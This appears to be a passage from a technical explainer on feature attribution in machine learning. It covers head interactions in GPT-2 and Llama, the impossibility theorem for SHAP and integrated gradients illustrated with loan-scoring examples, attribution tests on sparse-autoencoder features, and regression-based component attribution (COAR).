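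Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removal and solo rankings agreed less in larger versions of GPT-2, so weaker self-repair doesn't mean that interactions in general shrink with size. This finding is compatible with that of Gupta and colleagues, who studied only how the network responds to losing heads that act near the end. In GPT-2 small, many of the largest positive interactions involve earlier heads, such as L5H5 and L8H6, whose output matters only if later heads use it.

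Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) searched a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for circuits that do the Mary-and-John task, and found measurable interactions in three of five examples. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating the ten most important heads together had 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects for one form of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others. The paper measured these effects by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change, so heads whose effects on the scores simply add can look like substitutes.

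Gong and colleagues also tried their method on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's four main heads for continuing repeated sequences, then ten more that the method selected. In all eight models, removing those ten did more damage than removing ten random heads. But a gradient method that uses only the intact model did about as well on average, so we can't infer much from this result about how large the interactions are.

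Two studies of Llama 3.1 8B reach different conclusions about whether interactions between heads are worth modelling. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to decide which heads to remove while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than an additive method did, and interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five heads that matter most for school mathematics. Removing the heads its additive method found did about as much damage as removing those ProxySPEX found, and the additive method used 300 runs of the model instead of 500. However, ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it searched only three layers, with a tenth of its usual number of runs.

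Interactions between heads matter more for removing many heads without harming the model than for finding a few heads with large individual effects. A single score per head is enough to find those few, but choosing which heads to remove together requires knowing which can compensate for the loss of others.

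## Whether attributions predict what happens when something is changed

People often use an attribution to decide what to change. A rejected loan applicant who learns that having six credit cards added 30 points to the lender's score may conclude that a seventh would add a few more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can't be relied on to answer such questions better than random guessing. The problem arises even in a model with a single input, where there are no other causes to interact with.

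### The same credit and opposite advice

Suppose three models score loan applicants using only their number of credit cards. The applicant has six cards, and the baseline is having none:

| Model | No cards | 5 cards | 6 cards | 7 cards | Credit to the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 65 | 70 | 75 | +30 |
| B | 40 | 75 | 70 | 65 | +30 |
| C | 90 | 65 | 70 | 75 | −20 |

When there is only one feature, a complete method credits it with the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method therefore credit the cards with +30 in both A and B. But a seventh card raises the score by 5 in A and lowers it by 5 in B, where scores peak at four cards. Models A and C give the same scores as each other to people with five or more cards, yet the cards get +30 in A and −20 in C, because C gives high scores to people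 with no cards.

The theorem treats the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants a yes-or-no answer about how the model behaves near one input, such as whether another card would raise the score. A rule $h$ turns the list of credits $\phi(f)$ for a model $f$ into a probability of answering yes. The rule's *sensitivity* is its lowest chance of answering yes among all the models for which yes is correct. Its *specificity* is its lowest chance of answering no among all the models for which no is correct. Someone who ignores the credits and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the credits can guarantee more:

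$$\inf_{f \in \text{Yes}} h(\phi(f)) \;+\; \inf_{f \in \text{No}} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr] \;\le\; 1.$$

In the example, any rule that outputs yes with probability $p$ when the credit is +30 is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness and *linearity*. Linearity combines additivity with the requirement that if part of the model uses only one feature, all the credit for that part goes to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model can behave one way near the input and another way far from it. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

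The proof for several features uses the same kind of change that turned A into C. It adds to any model a term $g$ that depends only on feature $j$ and equals 0 near the feature's actual value and $c$ at the baseline. This leaves the model's behaviour near the input unchanged. By completeness, the new term has a total credit of $0 - c$, and by linearity all of it goes to feature $j$, so choosing $c$ can give feature $j$ any credit. Adding such a term for every feature can therefore make the credits match between a model for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no. A rule that uses only the credits must then treat the two models alike.

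This construction works only if the model can be changed at the baseline without changing it near the input. With a baseline of five cards instead of none, the credits in the table would be +5, −5 and +5, which correctly predict the effect of a seventh card. The theorem also doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, since the credits then reveal the slopes, but such a user could read the slopes directly. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, describes this as a general pattern, in which explanations have useful guarantees only in settings simple enough not to need explanations.

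### Complements as a second source of error

When features interact, the credit a feature receives can differ from the effect of changing it, even when the model does nothing unexpected far from the input. For example, let $f = xy$, with an input of (2, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). SHAP and integrated gradients both credit each feature with 3. Raising $x$ by 1 adds 3 to the output and raising $y$ by 1 adds 2, while resetting either one to zero reduces the output by the full 6.

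A nearer baseline also brings the credits closer to the removal effects. Starting from (1, 2), the credits are 2.5 for $x$ and 1.5 for $y$, and the removal effects are 3 and 2. The gap is smaller because the interaction to be divided has shrunk from 6 to 1. However, these credits account for only the rise from 2 to 6.

### Tests on trained networks

A method that fails in a theorem's worst case can still work well on the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image data sets and examined 20 test inputs per network. One task was *recourse*, finding how to change a feature to get a better result. The other was detecting *spurious features*, which affect the output although they should be irrelevant.

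SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effects of changes about as well as random guessing. Simple methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input, such as taking the gradient there, sometimes did better on tabular data, but none did better on images.

Defenders can reply that users often know something about a model that rules out the bad cases. If a lender requires scores to rise steadily with savings, a model like B can't occur for that feature. This is a good reason to build such requirements into a model. Nobody designed the networks in the experiments to mislead, so the results suggest that ordinary training doesn't rule out the bad cases.

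A model's credits can also mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that in 68% of 77 public data sets, retraining with another random seed changed which feature SHAP ranked first. According to the paper, SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values, but equally good models can rely on different features when those features carry overlapping information. The results of any method that explains a single model therefore depend on which model was trained. A hospital that changed its treatment of patients because of the top-ranked feature might have chosen a different treatment if the model had been retrained.

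### Tests inside language models

Researchers have also compared the credit given to a language model's internal features with the effects of intervening on them. They often find these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions predict the effects of changing features in GPT-2 small when it processes film reviews. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that use the features to predict whether a review is positive, and divided credit for the probes' outputs among the features using SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. They then changed each of 116 features in GPT-2 and measured how far its next-word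 prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

With a non-linear probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. For both SHAP and integrated gradients, the size of a feature's credit correlated at only about 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing that feature, and the sign of the credit didn't predict the direction of the effect at all. Agreement between two attribution methods therefore isn't evidence that either predicts the effect of an intervention.

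Part of this gap arises because SHAP compares a feature's current activation with its average, while turning the feature up changes it from its current activation. Suppose a feature in a linear probe has a weight of +2 and an average activation of 1, and is currently silent. Its SHAP credit is −2 because its absence lowers the output, but turning it up by 1 would raise the output by 2. In their main test, Xie and Al-Moubayed turned features up, and the linear probe's weights predicted the direction of the effect better than SHAP did, with a correlation of 0.41.

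SHAP was also explaining the probe, not GPT-2. A probe may use a feature that has no effect on GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful", in which case even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail this test. The result is therefore stronger evidence against explaining a language model through a probe than against SHAP itself.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, reach a similar conclusion about probes and offer an alternative. They first specify an intervention, such as setting one feature to zero, then estimate its effect from the model's gradient. In four pairings of a language model with an autoencoder, this estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe can score below 50% because it reads features only at the last word, so it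 wrongly predicts no change when the ablated feature is active only at earlier words.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. One method looks for features whose activity correlates with the answer. Ablating the feature it ranked first hardly changed the probability, while ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%. The gradient's predictions were close to both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the data, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

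They also prove that no amount of such correlational evidence is enough, in general, to predict an intervention's effect. Recorded activations vary only in certain directions, and an intervention usually pushes the network in another. Two networks could give the same outputs for every recorded activation and still respond in opposite ways to the intervention. A researcher who has the network itself can avoid this problem by computing the gradient or making the change. But the gradient estimate is a form of attribution patching, so it can be wrong for large changes.

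Other tests also show that success depends on what the scores are used to predict. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calculates how strongly each part of a network influences later attention heads or MLPs, then cuts only that connection and measures the rise in perplexity. Within a layer, the correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.96 in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the effect of ablating tokens in the written reasoning of two models. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. A possible reason given in the paper is that most tokens have scores near zero, where noise matters more. Such scores may still help a researcher find a few influential tokens, but the order of the rest is not very informative.

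### Integrated gradients between neighbouring layers

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) use integrated gradients to measure how strongly each feature in one layer of a network affects each feature in the next. They choose this method because it is the only one that satisfies five requirements, including completeness and linearity. Consistency under a change of coordinates is the most important requirement for internal parts. A layer's activations form a vector that researchers can describe using many different sets of axes, and an attribution shouldn't depend on which set they choose.

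Integrated gradients still meet both of the theorem's conditions, so this doesn't answer it directly, but the step between neighbouring layers is much simpler than a whole network. Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz)$, which multiplies the activations $z$ by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the layer's constant terms as one more activation and use a baseline of zero. Doubling $z$ then doubles the output, so the gradient is the same all along the line from the baseline to $z$. The average gradient therefore equals the gradient at the actual activations, and the credit correctly predicts the effect of a small change, without distortion from the baseline.

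The argument doesn't extend to an early layer's effect on the final output, because the many layers in between can make that effect highly nonlinear. Even a single layer responds differently to a large change than to a small one if the large change pushes some of its values below zero.

Their experiments give the method modest support. They removed connections from a network, weakest first, to find out how many it could lose while keeping its accuracy. Their wider method, which also picks a new set of axes for each layer, helped them interpret a small network that does modular addition. In an image classifier, it found sparser connections than a standard choice of axes did. It brought no substantial improvement in two language models, one of them GPT-2 small, but this may be due to the choice of axes rather than to integrated gradients.

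### Fitting scores to predict ablations

Instead of deriving credits from axioms and then hoping that they predict interventions, a researcher can choose the credits that predict interventions best. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). For one image and a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters that each detect some pattern, it works as follows:

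1. Set a random 5% of the filters to zero and record the margin, the score of the right label minus the highest score of a wrong one.
2. Repeat this with 100,000 different random sets.
3. Fit one number per filter, plus a constant, so that adding the numbers of the remaining filters comes as close as possible to the recorded margins.
4. Test the predictions on new random sets.

The theorem doesn't apply to COAR, because the constant frees the scores from having to add up to a difference from a baseline. Shah and colleagues compared its predictions with those of other methods. The table gives the average correlation with the true margins for new sets of the same size:

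| | ResNet-18, 10% removed | ResNet-50, 5% removed | Vision transformer, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAR | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Sum of single removal effects | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Gradient estimate of those effects | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Better of two methods based on integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The single removal effects are all exact, but adding them predicts joint removals much less well than COAR does. The poor results in the bottom row are weaker evidence against those two methods than they seem, because the methods measure the flow of influence from a baseline image and were not designed to predict what happens when a filter's weights become zero. COAR is trained on the same kind of change that the test uses.

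COAR also works for language models, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 for GPT-2 on children's stories and 0.58 to 0.66 for Phi-2, a newer model, on yes-or-no questions about a text. These figures are good for a method that ignores interactions, but a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation between sets unexplained. Predictions also get worse when conditions differ from those in training. When Shah and colleagues removed 10% of ResNet-50's filters instead of 5%, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

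The bakery shows why. Suppose the oven and the baker are each missing on a random 5% of days. COAR would then give the oven a score of

$$0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 20 = 86.5,$$

because the baker is present on 95% of days, when the oven adds 90, and absent on the rest, when it adds 20. The baker's score would be 76.5. These scores are excellent for predicting a day when one of the two is missing, but they predict a loss of 163 when both are, and the true loss is 100. For the two interchangeable ovens, each score would be 5. Losing both would cost 100 instead of the predicted 10, but this would happen on only one day in 400, so it would hardly count in the fit.

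High accuracy on random sets can therefore hide large errors on the sets that matter most. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name movers and their backups interact far more than random sets of heads do. Gong and colleagues measured the interactions pair by pair and found a block of strong interactions among these heads. A test that removes random heads would rarely remove enough of this block at once to reveal it.

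Shah and colleagues did test some deliberately chosen sets. They used COAR to find eight filters whose removal would impair ResNet-50's recognition of chain-link fences. Removing them cut accuracy on that category from 66% to 20%, with no visible damage to other categories. In another network, trained to label any image with a blue square as an aeroplane, removing 25 filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. These edits show that additive scores can be useful for choosing what to change, but not that they predict the size of the change.

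A natural extension is to fit terms for groups of parts as well. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that physicists will need such terms to understand networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. If all three pairs in a group of three measurements are strongly linked, the cause could be one joint fluctuation or three unrelated pairwise effects, and a list of pairs doesn't show which. Computation is a further problem, since COAR already takes 100,000 runs to explain one of ResNet-50's predictions without any group terms, although a fifth as many runs gave nearly the same accuracy in the smaller ResNet-18.

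### Four checks

Someone who receives an attribution can ask for a few more runs of the model before acting on it. Suppose model B from the start of this section also considers whether applicants have a permanent job:

| | No permanent job | Permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| No cards | 10 | 40 |
| Six cards | 20 | 70 |

The applicant has six cards and a permanent job. With the top left cell as the baseline, SHAP attributes 20 points to the cards and 40 to the job.

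The applicant can begin by comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Resetting only the cards lowers the score by 30 and resetting only the job lowers it by 50, which add up to 80, but resetting both lowers it by 60. The two features interact, so the credits include a share of an effect they produce together. This check matters most for people who study the parts of networks. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, nearly every such study uses scores for single parts to choose sets of parts. The set to test is the one the researcher plans to remove, because a random set may look additive when the chosen one isn't.

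Next, the applicant can ask for each feature's solo effect and removal effect. These are 10 and 30 points for the cards, and 30 and 50 for the job. The cards' credit of 20 matches neither effect. Giving up all six cards would lower the score by 30 points for someone with a permanent job, but by only 10 for someone without a permanent job.

A third check is to change the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with four cards and a permanent job, who scores 80, the job gets no credit and the cards get −10. The credit for the cards has changed from positive to negative, although the model and the applicant being explained are the same. Both figures are correct, but they support opposite advice, and the negative one is more relevant to an applicant who already has some cards.

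The last check is to run the model with the change under consideration. With five cards the applicant would score 75, and with seven the score would be 65, so closing one card would help and opening another would hurt. This takes two runs and doesn't require dividing credit. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once users have defined their task concretely, running the model repeatedly can do better than many complex attribution methods. Testing a range of possible changes takes more runs, about 20,000 for one direct test in their analysis.

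A direct query can give a wrong prediction if it leaves out part of the change. If closing a card also shortens the applicant's recorded credit history, and the lender's model uses that history, the applicant has to change both inputs in the query. The applicant can't learn from the model that closing a card shortens the history, because that depends on how the bank keeps its records.
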